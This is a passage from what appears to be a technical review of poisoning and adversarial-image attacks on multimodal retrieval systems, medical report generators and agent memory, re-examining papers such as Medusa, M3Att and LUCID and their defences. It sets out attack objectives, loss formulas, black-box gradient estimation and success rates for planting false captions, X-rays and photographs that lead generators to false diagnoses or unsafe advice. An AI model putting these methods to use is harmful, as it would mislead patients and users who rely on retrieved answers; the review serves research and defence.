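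The attack success rate divided by the retrieval rate was 60% before the defence and 67% after it. The generator was therefore about as easy to persuade as before when it received a planted item, and the whole benefit came from the retriever. RoCLIP, adapted here to re-rank items by how well image and caption fit together, failed because it left a planted item in the top three for every query. Success fell only from 60% to 58%. In the matching version of the attack, the image fits its text, so a consistency check detects little.

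The 18% may also be evidence about transfer. Liu, Lai and colleagues say the defence works because a perturbation loses its effect when the altered encoder processes the image again, which suggests that the images were built against the unaltered encoder. If so, a small change to the retriever stopped most of them. But this change was designed to resist such images, unlike an ordinary update. The training pairs also contained the user's question, so the defended retriever may have learned to discount repeated questions as well as pixel patterns.

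They did not test the version that uses an exact copy of the user's photograph, and there is little reason to expect their defence to block it. A retriever would have to stop ranking the most similar picture first in order to rank the copy lower.

### Changing only the caption

*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) presents MM-MEPA, an attack that changes only the text attached to an image, such as a caption, tags or a web page's alt text, and leaves the image unperturbed. It suits settings where staff control the pictures but many people can edit the descriptions, such as product listings and news archives.

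The attack looks for a caption that is close to the user's question but still fits the picture. With q, v and c for the vectors of the question, the picture and the caption, the objective is

maximize q · c, subject to v · c ≥ τ

GPT-4.1 mini writes candidate captions that contain a plausible wrong answer, and the attack keeps the best one that meets the threshold τ. This ensures the caption is close enough to the picture to pass an automatic check of whether the two belong together. In models with a modality gap, texts lie closer to other texts than to pictures, so a caption worded like the question also has an advantage without any perturbation.

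Edemacu and Shokri plant one caption per question and test four retrievers with two open generators, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The system passes one item to the generator on MultimodalQA and two on WebQA. These are the results in per cent, with the rate for BLIP-2 before the rate for LLaVA:

| Retriever | MultimodalQA, planted caption retrieved | MultimodalQA, attack succeeds | WebQA, planted caption retrieved | WebQA, attack succeeds |
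|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.4 | 50.0 / 40.1 | 89.1 | 64.5 / 52.4 |
| FLAVA | 38.3 | 48.0 / 36.6 | 89.1 | 63.9 / 51.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 43.5 | 53.0 / 40.1 | 94.1 | 66.7 / 54.7 |
| SigLIP | 86.5 | 91.6 / 73.3 | 11.4 | 25.4 / 24.2 |

Retrieval rates on CLIP, FLAVA (an open model from Meta) and OpenCLIP are within about five points of each other on both datasets. This is expected of an attack that works through meaning, since all three models have learned which sentences resemble each other. The test isn't perfectly strict, because choosing the best caption requires some embedding model, and Edemacu and Shokri do not say which one they used. They do assume an attacker who knows neither the retriever nor the generator. If they used CLIP, the CLIP row measures success on the surrogate, but the other rows would still count as transfer, and their rates are nearly the same.

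The SigLIP row is of little use. Before any attack, this retriever found the right picture for only 15.2% of MultimodalQA questions, against 96.5% for CLIP. SigLIP normally performs much better, so the set-up may be faulty. A planted caption can easily outrank genuine items when they rank so badly. On WebQA, SigLIP usually returned neither the genuine nor the planted item. The abstract's success rate of up to 91% comes from this retriever. Without it, the range is 37% to 53% on MultimodalQA and 52% to 67% on WebQA.

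Some success rates in the table are higher than the retrieval rates. An attack counts as successful if the generator's answer appears anywhere in the planted caption, which can happen by chance with a short answer such as a colour. The MultimodalQA success rates also appear to be calculated over 202 questions, and the retrieval rates over 230. On those totals, CLIP returned the planted caption for 93 questions, but 101 of BLIP-2's answers counted as successes, so at least eight successes did not come from retrieving the caption. On WebQA with SigLIP, half or more of the successes may be accidental in this way.

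On WebQA, with CLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator, the share of correct answers fell from 36.0% to 5.8%. CLIP still placed a genuine image among the two retrieved items for 52.8% of questions and the planted caption for 89.1%, so both were retrieved for at least 42%. BLIP-2 still did not give the correct answer in most of those cases. Both generators are old open models, though, and a newer one might rely more on the image when the caption contradicts it.

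Rewording the questions hardly helped. With paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 mini, retrieval rates for the planted captions changed by at most 1.3 points, and no success rate fell by more than 4.5 points. Checking whether image and caption belong together did not help either, because similarity scores for planted captions were distributed much like those for genuine ones. The threshold τ is meant to ensure this.

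### Where the text does not reach the generator

All these attacks depend on the system giving the attacker's text to the generator, a design choice that an operator can change. Liang and colleagues point out that many systems generate captions automatically, use them only for the search, and give the generator only the picture. In such a system, the attacker's false description has no effect on the answer. The attacker would need a picture that is itself false, like those in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

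Text is also easier to check. Liang and colleagues ran the payloads of several attacks through a filter that looks for attempts to manipulate the model and then checks factual claims on the web. The filter stopped every payload of PoisonedEye, an attack on image-text pairs that relies on written instructions. It often stopped PoisonedRAG and the attack by Ha and colleagues, both of which state the false claim in words. Liang and colleagues do not report a rate for *POISONED-MRAG*, but its text has the same two parts as PoisonedRAG's, so the filter would probably catch many of its descriptions. The filter should do worse on claims that no public source covers, such as a figure in a company's internal file.

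The closed generators in *POISONED-MRAG* date from March 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. The later tests by Liu, Lai and colleagues and by Edemacu and Shokri use only open generators. Liang and colleagues test newer closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on edited photographs without false text. The closest later test on closed models is a medical study by Yang and colleagues, in which an attacker who does not know the queries plants perturbed images with accompanying text. *Query-Agnostic Poisoning of Medical Multimodal RAG*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's database of attacks, lists GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the models in that study. Because the attacker cannot repeat the user's question or copy the user's picture, the results would not show whether current closed models still follow the planted descriptions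 in *POISONED-MRAG* as often as the models of early 2025 did.

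## Surrogate ensembles against medical retrieval systems

An attacker can optimize a perturbation on several open models at once to try to make it work on an unfamiliar retriever. Shereen and colleagues did this with their document page but tested it only on models used in the optimization. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) test perturbations on retrievers left out of the ensemble. They attack medical systems that retrieve stored radiology reports for a patient's chest X-ray and pass them to a vision-language model, which writes a new report.

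### The user's X-ray and the stored reports

Medusa perturbs the X-ray that the user submits and adds nothing to the collection. The X-ray shows healthy lungs, but the retriever matches it with reports on patients who had pneumonia. The generator relies on those reports and describes pneumonia in the new patient. Shang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud as a motive.

Vetting every stored item therefore does not protect against this attack. But the altered X-ray affects only the query that contains it, while a planted image can mislead every later user whose query retrieves it.

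Medusa's results are still relevant to planted images because cosine similarity is symmetric. If a perturbation moves an X-ray towards certain texts on an unseen encoder, it does so whether the X-ray is the query or a stored item. However, success is much easier in Medusa's setting. Each of its two collections holds 1,000 reports of a disease and 1,000 normal reports, so a query vector moved to a random place would retrieve two or three disease reports in the top five. A planted image moved to a random place would reach the top five of 2,000 items for 0.25% of queries. Medusa's success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a planted image would be retrieved.

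### The objective and the penalty

Let v be the vector of the altered X-ray on one surrogate, t₊ the vector of the correct report, and t₁ to t_K the vectors of false reports that the attacker has chosen. The loss on that surrogate is

L = −log( A / (A + B) ), with A = Σₖ exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ) and B = exp(cos(v, t₊)/τ)

The constant τ, set to 0.07, amplifies small differences in similarity. The loss is near zero when the X-ray is much closer to the false reports than to the correct one.

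The attack minimizes the average of this loss over an ensemble of four image-text encoders. Three of them, MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT, specialize in medical images. Shang and colleagues also include a general CLIP model because medical encoders differ in their data and design, and a perturbation can overfit to them.

They add a penalty for disagreement among the surrogates:

P = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖gⱼ − ḡ‖²

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on surrogate j, ḡ is the average gradient and n is the number of surrogates. P is the variance of the gradients, and the attack minimizes the average loss plus 0.1 · P. Shang and colleagues borrow the idea from invariant risk minimization, which trains a model on data from several sources so that it relies on patterns common to all of them. Medusa treats each surrogate as a source.

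Agreement among surrogates might predict success on an unseen model because averaging their gradients keeps the response to the image that most competent encoders share and partly cancels the surrogate-specific bias that Yu and colleagues described. Suppose each model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a model-specific part of length 2, with all these parts at right angles to each other. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine of 0.20 with an unseen model's gradient. Averaging four surrogates raises the cosine to 0.32, but adding more could not raise it above 0.45, because the unseen model's gradient has its own model-specific part.

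The benefit of an ensemble depends on how independent the surrogates are. If four encoders share an architecture, their agreement may come from that architecture and would then not extend to an unseen model built differently.

As Shang and colleagues define the penalty P, it may not measure agreement. They take each gradient with respect to the surrogate's own embedding vector, and the coordinates of two models' embeddings are unrelated. Swapping two coordinates in both the image and text vectors of one model would change P but leave every cosine, and so every search result, unchanged. When the coordinates are unrelated, P is roughly proportional to the average squared length of the gradients, which become short once the attack succeeds on a surrogate by a wide margin. The penalty may therefore help by favoring a wide margin on every surrogate, which could also improve transfer. This objection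 does not apply if the code compares gradients at the pixels, which all surrogates share.

The optimization also divides the surrogates into two groups. An inner loop applies the loss and the penalty to one group, and an outer loop refines the perturbation on the other. The appendix lists these loops one after the other, with 5 inner steps and 100 outer steps. If they run in that order, the penalty acts only in the first 5 of 105 steps, so the code may well nest the loops instead. Either way, the optimization uses the second group, so that group is not held out.

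### How closely the surrogates resemble the victims

Shang and colleagues attack three medical retrievers and list the main features of all the models:

| Model | Role | Image encoder | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | victim | ViT-B/16 | PMC-OA |
| MONET | victim | ResNet-50 | MIMIC-CXR |
| BiomedCLIP | victim | ViT-L/14 | Medifics |
| MGVLA | surrogate | ViT-B/16 | CheXpertPlus |
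| MedCLIP | surrogate | ViT-B/16 | CheXpert |
| LoVT | surrogate | Swin-Tiny | ROCO |
| CLIP | surrogate | ViT-B/16 | general images |

ViT and Swin are transformers, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Shang and colleagues write that the surrogates' architectures and data are completely different from those of the retrievers. That is true of the fine-tuning data, but PMC-CLIP has the same type of image encoder as three of the four surrogates. The list may also be wrong about BiomedCLIP, whose public release has a ViT-B/16 image encoder, not a ViT-L/14. If so, BiomedCLIP is closer to the surrogates than it appears here.

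Shang and colleagues are also inconsistent about which models they held out. They name the four surrogates above but then describe a leave-one-out design, in which one model is the target retriever and "the other two" serve as surrogates. This could mean that an attack on PMC-CLIP uses MONET, BiomedCLIP and the general CLIP. Whichever models served as surrogates, the target takes no part in the optimization, so the test is strict, but the choice affects how closely the ensemble resembles the target.

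### Success rates on the held-out retrievers

The test images are 100 chest X-rays that the system had classified as normal. The retriever returns five reports, and the generator is either LLaVA or its medical version, LLaVA-Med, both with 7 billion parameters. An attack succeeds if the judge, a language model called DeepSeek, finds the disease in the generated report. DeepSeek agreed with medical annotators on 96.6% of 500 reports. Its precision and recall imply that it found disease in about 2.4% of the normal reports.

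These are the success rates (%) for pneumonia at a budget of 8/255, with LLaVA-Med listed before LLaVA. ENS and SVRE are older ensemble attacks that Shang and colleagues adapted to this task.

| Attack | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medusa | 98 / 90 | 63 / 62 | 66 / 57 |
| Medusa without the penalty | 89 / 81 | 58 / 51 | 59 / 52 |
| Medusa without the general CLIP | 92 / 84 | 62 / 55 | 63 / 54 |
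| Medusa without both | 84 / 77 | 51 / 47 | 55 / 46 |
| ENS | 96 / 84 | 2 / 2 | 31 / 26 |
| SVRE | 93 / 90 | 2 / 5 | 27 / 24 |

On MONET and BiomedCLIP, Medusa succeeds for about 60% of X-rays. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the success rates at the same budget are between 46% and 68%. With LLaVA-Med, success on MONET for pneumonia rises from 14% at a budget of 2/255 to 87% at 32/255.

The abstract's average success rate of more than 90% depends on the largest budget, 32/255, which is four times the usual one. At that budget, the average over the three retrievers for pneumonia is 93% with LLaVA-Med but 82% with LLaVA. For edema, it is 83% with either generator.

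PMC-CLIP is a special case because every attack succeeds on it, even at 2/255. Shang and colleagues attribute this to weak robustness, but PMC-CLIP's resemblance to the surrogates could also explain it, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two. A test with random noise of the same size would have shown whether almost any change to the X-ray misleads this retriever.

Much of Medusa's lead over ENS and SVRE on the other two retrievers comes from moving the X-ray towards a false report. As adapted here, the older attacks only push it away from the correct one. On MONET this retrieves almost no pneumonia reports, and the 2% success rate is no higher than the judge's error rate. A larger budget does not help ENS, which still succeeds for only 2% of X-rays on MONET at 32/255, because it has no false report to move towards. With LLaVA-Med on MONET, Medusa without the penalty and the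 general CLIP reaches 51%, so the new loss and the two loops together account for 49 of the 61 points between ENS and the full attack.

Shang and colleagues also tried four ways of processing the X-ray before retrieval, and Medusa still succeeded for 39% to 57% of images. DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, reduced success the most, to 43% with LLaVA-Med and 39% with LLaVA. The researchers do not name the retriever for this test, so the exact reduction is unclear.

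### What the ensemble added

Removing the penalty lowers success by 5 to 11 points, removing the general CLIP lowers it by 1 to 7, and removing both lowers it by 11 to 15. Each rate comes from 100 X-rays, so a single difference of this size could be due to chance. But every difference is a decrease, which is some evidence of a real effect, even if the six columns share the same X-rays.

Shang and colleagues never ran Medusa with a single surrogate, so the ablation cannot show how much better several surrogates are than one. In the nearest comparison, adding one general model to the medical ones gains about 4 points on average, which is small compared with the effect of the loss.

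The rates in the table also describe the final report, not the search results. For retrieval, Shang and colleagues plot the number of pneumonia reports among the top one to five results for Medusa, ENS and SVRE. MONET and BiomedCLIP retrieve more of these reports under Medusa than under the other two attacks, while all three perform similarly on PMC-CLIP. But all three attacks use an ensemble, and none of the plots shows the count without the penalty or the general CLIP.

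The final rates may not measure retrieval alone. Shang and colleagues write that the generator receives the retrieved reports with the "original image". If they mean the unperturbed X-ray, the perturbation can affect the answer only through the retrieved reports, and every gain in the ablation is a gain in retrieval. If they mean the image the user submitted, the perturbation also reaches the generator. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, so adding a CLIP model to the ensemble could also have strengthened the attack on the generator.

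### Planted X-rays built on the retriever itself

For the owner of a medical collection, the more direct risk is that someone adds false records. *How to make medical AI systems safer* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a collection that accepts contributions and finds that pairs whose image and text conflict do the most damage. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes M3Att, an attack that plants X-rays or tissue images together with altered texts and works without knowing the queries. The retrieval system compares the user's image with the stored images and passes the best-matching pair to the generator.

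The attacker starts with a sample of images like those in the collection, sorts their vectors into 40 clusters, and perturbs one image per cluster, within a budget of 16/255, to move its vector towards the cluster's centre. A language model rewrites each image's text to change the severity, diagnosis or recommended follow-up while keeping the style. The 40 planted image-text pairs make up less than 1% of the collection.

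Aiming a poisoned image at the centre of a cluster works without knowledge of the queries because the centre is closer to a new query from that cluster than a typical genuine image is. Suppose every image in the cluster, including the query, lies at distance 1 from the centre, in directions roughly perpendicular to one another. Any two of them are then about 1.41 apart, but each is only 1 from the centre. Real clusters are less regular, and some genuine images will be closer to the query than the centre is.

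M3Att uses no surrogate ensemble. Yang and colleagues optimize the images on the retriever they attack, for each of three retrievers: CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP. In their white-box version they use its gradients. In their black-box version they estimate the gradient by adding small random changes u to the image x and measuring how the similarity S to the cluster's centre responds:

gradient ≈ average over u of [ (S(x + σu) − S(x − σu)) / 2σ ] · u

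σ is the size of the trial change. The estimate requires no weights, but it does require scores from the deployed encoder, although the stated threat model rules out access to the retriever's outputs. The black-box version is nearly as successful as the white-box one, which shows that hiding the weights gives little protection if an outsider can query the same encoder. This matters for systems that use a commercial embedding service, because anyone can buy access to it. An attacker who does not know which encoder the system uses cannot carry out this procedure.

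Yang and colleagues call their strategy "naturally transferable" because the clusters reflect the medical images rather than one model's features. Their experiments support the claim that the procedure transfers, since it works on all three retrievers when they repeat it for each one. They do not test whether an image built on one retriever works on another.

### Retrieval rate and loss of accuracy

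M3Att lowers the performance of the five generators by an average of 8.78% across question answering, report writing and image classification. The loss is much larger on queries for which the system retrieves a planted pair. These are the results for multiple-choice questions on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues rescale accuracy so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The two middle columns use SigLIP as the retriever.

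| Generator | No retrieval | Clean collection | Poisoned collection | Only queries that retrieve a planted pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 71.4 | 63.4 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 74.7 | 81.0 | 73.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.0 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3 | 61.9 | 55.0 | 30.2 |
| LLaVA-Med | 8.6 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 11.7 |

The four closed models do far worse with a planted pair than with no retrieval, so the false text overrides knowledge they already have. LLaVA-Med performs close to chance in every condition, so it has little accuracy to lose.

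The losses in the table imply that SigLIP ranked a planted pair first for about 22% of the MIMIC-CXR questions. With the poisoned collection, GPT-5 Chat's accuracy falls by 8.0 points overall and by 36.5 points on the queries that retrieve a planted pair. The first loss is 21.9% of the second, and the ratio is the same for the other closed models. The same calculation gives 20% for IU-XRay, another collection of chest X-rays, 31% for MHIST and about 9% for CRC100k and PCam, which are collections of tissue images.

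The proportion matches so exactly across models that Yang and colleagues probably calculated accuracy on the poisoned collection from the other figures instead of running the whole system on every question. Such a calculation assumes that questions that retrieve a planted pair are as difficult as the rest.

With CLIP as the retriever, one of the 40 planted pairs ranked first for 32.6% of IU-XRay queries and reached the top five for 75.9%. In a case study that apparently follows a single image, the perturbation raised the share of queries that found the image in the top five from 0.01%, which is what chance would give in a collection of 50,000 items, to about 5%. Yang and colleagues label this share as coverage of the test queries. The perturbation clearly works on the retriever it was built for, but the single image was still outside the top five for about 95% of queries.

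Screening the collection did little against M3Att. On IU-XRay with CLIP, the screen that most reduced planted pairs in the top five results checked whether image and text belong together. It lowered the share of queries with a planted pair in the top five from 75.9% to 57.9%. People also found the false texts hard to spot. Two doctoral candidates in medicine searched 200 texts, 20 of them false, and had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.49.

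### The missing test

Neither study measures how much an ensemble would help an attack that plants images. Medusa uses an ensemble and tests on held-out retrievers, but it alters the query. M3Att does alter stored images, using the deployed retriever. A test could perturb M3Att's images using several medical encoders, plant them without further changes in a collection searched by a retriever outside the ensemble, and compare them with the same images unperturbed. Yang and colleagues use such unperturbed images as a control, but only to measure the generators' final performance.

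The geometry gives some reason to expect more transfer here than with an irrelevant document page. In the simplified cluster, if the perturbation moves the planted image only a quarter of the way to the centre on an unseen retriever, the image would be 0.75 from the centre and 1.25 from a typical query. That is still closer to the query than a typical genuine image, which is 1.41 away. Whether it is close enough to be retrieved depends on how close the nearest of the thousands of genuine images are. An ensemble would help to the extent that it moves the image closer to the centre on encoders the attacker has never used.

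## Surrogate ensembles against the image memory of agents

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) uses an ensemble to alter images that a system stores and later retrieves, which the two medical attacks do not do. The target is an AI agent, here a chat assistant that keeps its past conversations, including the user's photographs, and searches them when a new question refers to them. This memory works like the collections in earlier sections, except that it consists of the user's own conversations. The attack, LUCID, perturbs a photograph before it reaches the agent, for instance on a compromised image host. The attacker supposedly changes no text and has no access to the retriever or the generator.

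### What the agent stores

Bouzidi and colleagues attack five memory systems. Four of them (MuRAG, NGMemory, AUGUSTUS and UniversalRAG) store each conversation turn as text with the original image, and compute a single vector from both using GME, the same retriever that Shereen and colleagues tested. MuRAG ranks the turns by cosine similarity. NGMemory also links similar turns in a graph and follows the links from the best matches. In AUGUSTUS, half of the score depends on keywords that the question and the turn share. UniversalRAG first uses a language model to decide whether the question calls for text, images or no search at all. The generator receives the retrieved turns with their images.

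The fifth system, Mem0, searches only text. A vision-language model describes each photograph, and a language model extracts separate facts from the description and the conversation. To enter this memory, a perturbation has to mislead the model that writes the description.

The surrogates are three versions of CLIP: ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and a model trained on the public LAION dataset. The attacker never optimizes against GME or any of the five closed generators, which are GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One further experiment replaces GME with CLIP ViT-B/32, CLIP-336 (a version of CLIP that takes larger images) or SigLIP. The ViT-B/32 results do not measure transfer, since that model is one of the surrogates.

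### Balancing the surrogates

The simplest ensemble attack maximizes the average cosine similarity between the perturbed image and a target image across all surrogates. Each step follows the sum of the surrogates' gradients, so one model with a large gradient can dominate. If three gradients at right angles have lengths 10, 1 and 1, their sum has a cosine of 0.99 with the longest and 0.10 with each of the others, and the perturbation would mainly fit the first surrogate. Medusa counters this with a penalty on the variance of the gradients. LUCID instead takes its objective from FOA-Attack, which Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*.

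An image encoder of the CLIP type produces one vector for the whole picture and one for each small patch. FOA-Attack compares the whole-picture vectors by cosine similarity. It also sorts the patch vectors of each image into n clusters and matches the cluster centres by optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. For cluster centres aᵢ of the perturbed image and bⱼ of the target, the local loss is

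L_local = min over π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

where the entries of π are not negative and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1/n. Every part of the target must therefore find a match in the perturbed image.

Suppose the target shows a car on a road, and the perturbed image has two clusters, A and B. In this invented example, A is at distance 0.2 from the car and 0.3 from the road, while B is at distance 0.3 from the car and 0.9 from the road. If each cluster took its nearest match, both would go to the car, at an average distance of 0.25, and nothing would push the image towards the road. Optimal transport matches A to the road and B to the car, at an average distance of 0.30, so the optimization has to improve both matches.

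Bouzidi and colleagues credit this combined objective with keeping one model from dominating. But the matching takes place inside each surrogate and does not balance one against another. In FOA-Attack, a separate set of weights does that. A surrogate whose loss is falling quickly gets a lower weight, so the optimization pays more attention to the others. LUCID uses a variant that depends on the current similarity sₘ between the perturbed image and the target on surrogate m:

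wₘ = exp(−sₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ)

This correction is mild. With similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44, so a surrogate with a gradient ten times as long as the others would still dominate the sum.

Jia and colleagues measured what each part contributes by showing 100 perturbed images directly to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Removing the weights lowered the success rate from 81% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% on Claude. Removing the transport term lowered it to 76% and 12%. The full method starts with three clusters and tries again with five if the attack fails. With only three clusters, it also reached 76% and 12%, the same as without the transport term. The gain may therefore come mostly from the second attempt, and differences this small could also be due to chance with 100 images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial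 Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) has since replaced the matching with unbalanced transport, which does not require a full match for every part of the target.

LUCID adds a term of its own, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the perturbed image and the target's caption. Memory systems may describe images in words, so this term is meant to make a model write the target's description for the perturbed image. Bouzidi and colleagues did not test the attack without this term or with fewer than three surrogates, so their results do not isolate the effect of the ensemble or the caption term.

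### Success by memory system and generator

The tests use Mem-Gallery, a set of five long fictional conversations with 1,071 turns, about a third of which include an image. In the "poisoning" attack, a perturbed photograph replaces one in an existing turn relevant to a benchmark question. In the "injection" attack, the experimenters add a new turn with a perturbed photograph and write a question about it. The answer the attacker wants is false, for example that a dish is safe for a user who is allergic to one of its ingredients, or that someone other than the real author wrote a book. The perturbation budget is 16/255. For comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues also plant the real target image with its caption.

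These are the results in per cent with GPT-4o as the generator:

| Memory system | Poisoning: image retrieved | Poisoning: answer resembles target | Injection: image retrieved | Injection: attacker's answer given | Injection with the real target image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUGUSTUS | 54.4 | 48.3 | 62.5 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| MuRAG | 91.7 | 81.5 | 100 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Mem0 | 69.5 | 61.8 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
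| NGMemory | 41.9 | 37.2 | 100 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| UniversalRAG | 89.2 | 79.3 | 93.8 | 56.3 | 56.3 |

The average success rate is about 62% for poisoning and 59% for injection. The poisoning figure overstates the harm to answers, because it counts any response that resembles the target image, even if it answers the question correctly. The reported loss of correct answers is only about 17% on every system, partly because the surrounding conversation often contains the answer. The retrieval rates for poisoning do not measure transfer, because the altered turn keeps its original text, which already matches the question.

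All the injection rates are multiples of 6.25%, which implies 16 questions per system. MuRAG's 75% is 12 successes out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 93%. Most differences between the systems, and between the perturbed and the real target image, are therefore too small to interpret.

The next table keeps UniversalRAG as the memory system and changes the generator. GPT-4o mini's injection rates are consistent with a set of 80 questions, while the other generators again had 16.

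| Generator | Poisoning: image retrieved | Poisoning: answer resembles target | Injection: attacker's answer given | Injection with the real target image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 89.2 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 85.7 | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 56.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2 | 89.2 | 62.5 | 43.8 |

GPT-4o's poisoning rate is 89.2% here but 79.3% in the previous table, for what appears to be the same test. Claude's results in the two attacks are harder to reconcile. In the poisoning attack, its answers almost never resembled the target, although the system retrieved the perturbed image for four questions in five. In the injection attack, Claude gave the attacker's answer to 9 of 16 questions. If the perturbation seldom changes how Claude interprets the image, many of those nine answers must have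 another cause. Some may be guesses, since the attacker's answer is "yes" in two of the four question categories.

### The part played by text

The caption is another possible explanation. Bouzidi and colleagues describe LUCID as an attack on the image alone, but their appendix says that poisoning also replaces the caption with one that names the false answer at its beginning and end. Injection first pairs an unperturbed photograph with the target's caption, and the final version has what the appendix calls an "adversarial image caption". This could be a description that a model wrote after seeing the perturbed photograph, which would be a genuine effect of transfer, or the planted caption.

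The injection results on NGMemory suggest that at least some captions were planted. Half of the questions ask for the exact name of a place or an author in the target image. The attack succeeded 13 times out of 16, so GPT-4o must have given the name the attacker wanted at least five times. A faint pixel pattern seems unlikely to convey a name like "Paula Young" so reliably, especially since FOA-Attack got GPT-4o to mention all three of a target's keywords for only 27% of images.

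The defence tests give some evidence that the perturbation matters too. With GPT-4o mini, blurring each image and captioning it again lowered the average injection success on four memory systems from 35.9% to 15.6%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 18.8%. If a model also wrote the captions in the undefended runs, the drop means the perturbation affected an unseen generator. Another defence checked captions before storage and blocked 17 of 20. It did not reduce success on MuRAG, NGMemory or AUGUSTUS, where the generator still received the perturbed image, so the image itself probably caused some of the false answers.

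Retrieval, by contrast, hardly depended on the perturbation. The average retrieval rate was 92% without a defence, 94% after blurring and 91% after compression. The wording of the planted turns explains this well. In the allergy category, the user asks the agent to remember the allergies and say whether the food is safe, and the later question is whether the dish in the photograph is safe for someone with that allergy. A competent text retriever would find the turn whatever the photograph showed.

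Testing the unperturbed photograph with the same text would show how much the perturbation adds. The attack's pipeline produces this version, labelled "text-only", but the results include only the clean conversation, the real target image and the perturbed image.

*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind for web agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. The attack plants false records in the agent's memory, and a visual trigger on the current page makes the agent retrieve them. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, text alone made the agent follow the attacker's goal in 76.5% of cases after retrieval. Hiding an instruction in the planted image raised this to 88.2%, and a perturbation computed on surrogate encoders raised it to 97.7%. The perturbation therefore added 9.5 percentage points on a generator that the attacker had not used to compute it.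 The retrieval rate was 96.2% in all three versions because it depended on the trigger, not the perturbation.

### Encoders trained differently

Bouzidi and colleagues chose CLIP surrogates because they expect most retrievers for multimodal memory to be trained as CLIP is, by contrasting matching and mismatched pairs of images and texts. From the experiment with four retrievers, they conclude that the weakness lies in the image-text alignment these models share, not in the quirks of a single encoder.

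With GME, all three memory systems tested retrieved the planted turn for at least 80% of questions and gave the attacker's answer for 45% to 60%. With SigLIP, the retrieval rate fell to between 15% and 45% for AUGUSTUS and NGMemory. If similarity to the surrogates predicted transfer, the attack should have worked better on SigLIP, which is much more closely related to CLIP than GME is.

Bouzidi and colleagues call GME's training objective "fundamentally different" in one place and contrastive in another. If it is contrastive, high success on GME and lower success on SigLIP would fit their explanation, because SigLIP's loss treats each pair separately. But the two models differ in many other ways. A simpler explanation is that GME may find the planted turn from its text, while SigLIP may be poor at finding any turn, as it was at finding pictures in Edemacu and Shokri's tests before any attack.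 Bouzidi and colleagues do not report each encoder's retrieval rate for unperturbed turns, which would distinguish these explanations.

The result on GME also looks very different from that of Shereen and colleagues, whose images built on CLIP-L never ranked first there. Their perturbation was half as large, and they used one surrogate retriever where LUCID uses three. They also planted a page with no accompanying text among 1,000 others, while LUCID planted a turn with a relevant message in Mem-Gallery conversations of about 200 turns each.

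A better test of the explanation would use an encoder trained without any text. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) includes one, DINOv2, in a simulated shop where an assistant remembers customers' photographs and recommends products. The attack uses CLIP, SigLIP and OpenCLIP as surrogates. In the transfer test among these three, it succeeded 81.2% of the time on the encoder used to build the image and 68.8% on the others. For DINOv2, Qian reports a gap of 30%. If this means percentage points, as it does for the other encoders, the success rate was about 51%.

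Attack success therefore seems to fall on an encoder trained differently, though about half of the attacks may still work. DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training data and cannot encode a written question, so the search must work differently. These differences mean the gap cannot be attributed to the training objective alone. Without a success rate for unperturbed photographs, it is also unclear how much of the 51% is due to transfer.

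Bouzidi and colleagues argue that their results undermine defences that rely on different encoders, whereas Qian thinks such diversity helps. Qian found that requiring CLIP and DINOv2 to agree lowered the attack's success, though it made the recommendations somewhat worse. Qian's test bears more directly on this question, since all the retrievers that Bouzidi and colleagues tried had learned from images paired with text. Even so, a second encoder can only help against the perturbation. If the words of a turn are enough to retrieve it, as they seem to be in Mem-Gallery, changing the image encoder will do little to keep the altered photograph from the generator.

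## Perturbed images shown directly to closed models

The planted turns in the agent-memory experiments contained both text and a perturbed photograph, so either could have misled the generator. In a separate line of research, researchers show a closed model a perturbed photograph, without the planted text or a retriever, and ask for a description. This corresponds to the generation condition in multimodal RAG, with the image forced into context, so even a high success rate is no evidence that a retriever would return the image.

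### Moving a photograph towards a target image

The attacker picks a target image, such as one of a kite in the sky, and perturbs an unrelated photograph until several open encoders assign similar vectors to both. The attack succeeds if a closed model describes the photograph as showing a kite.

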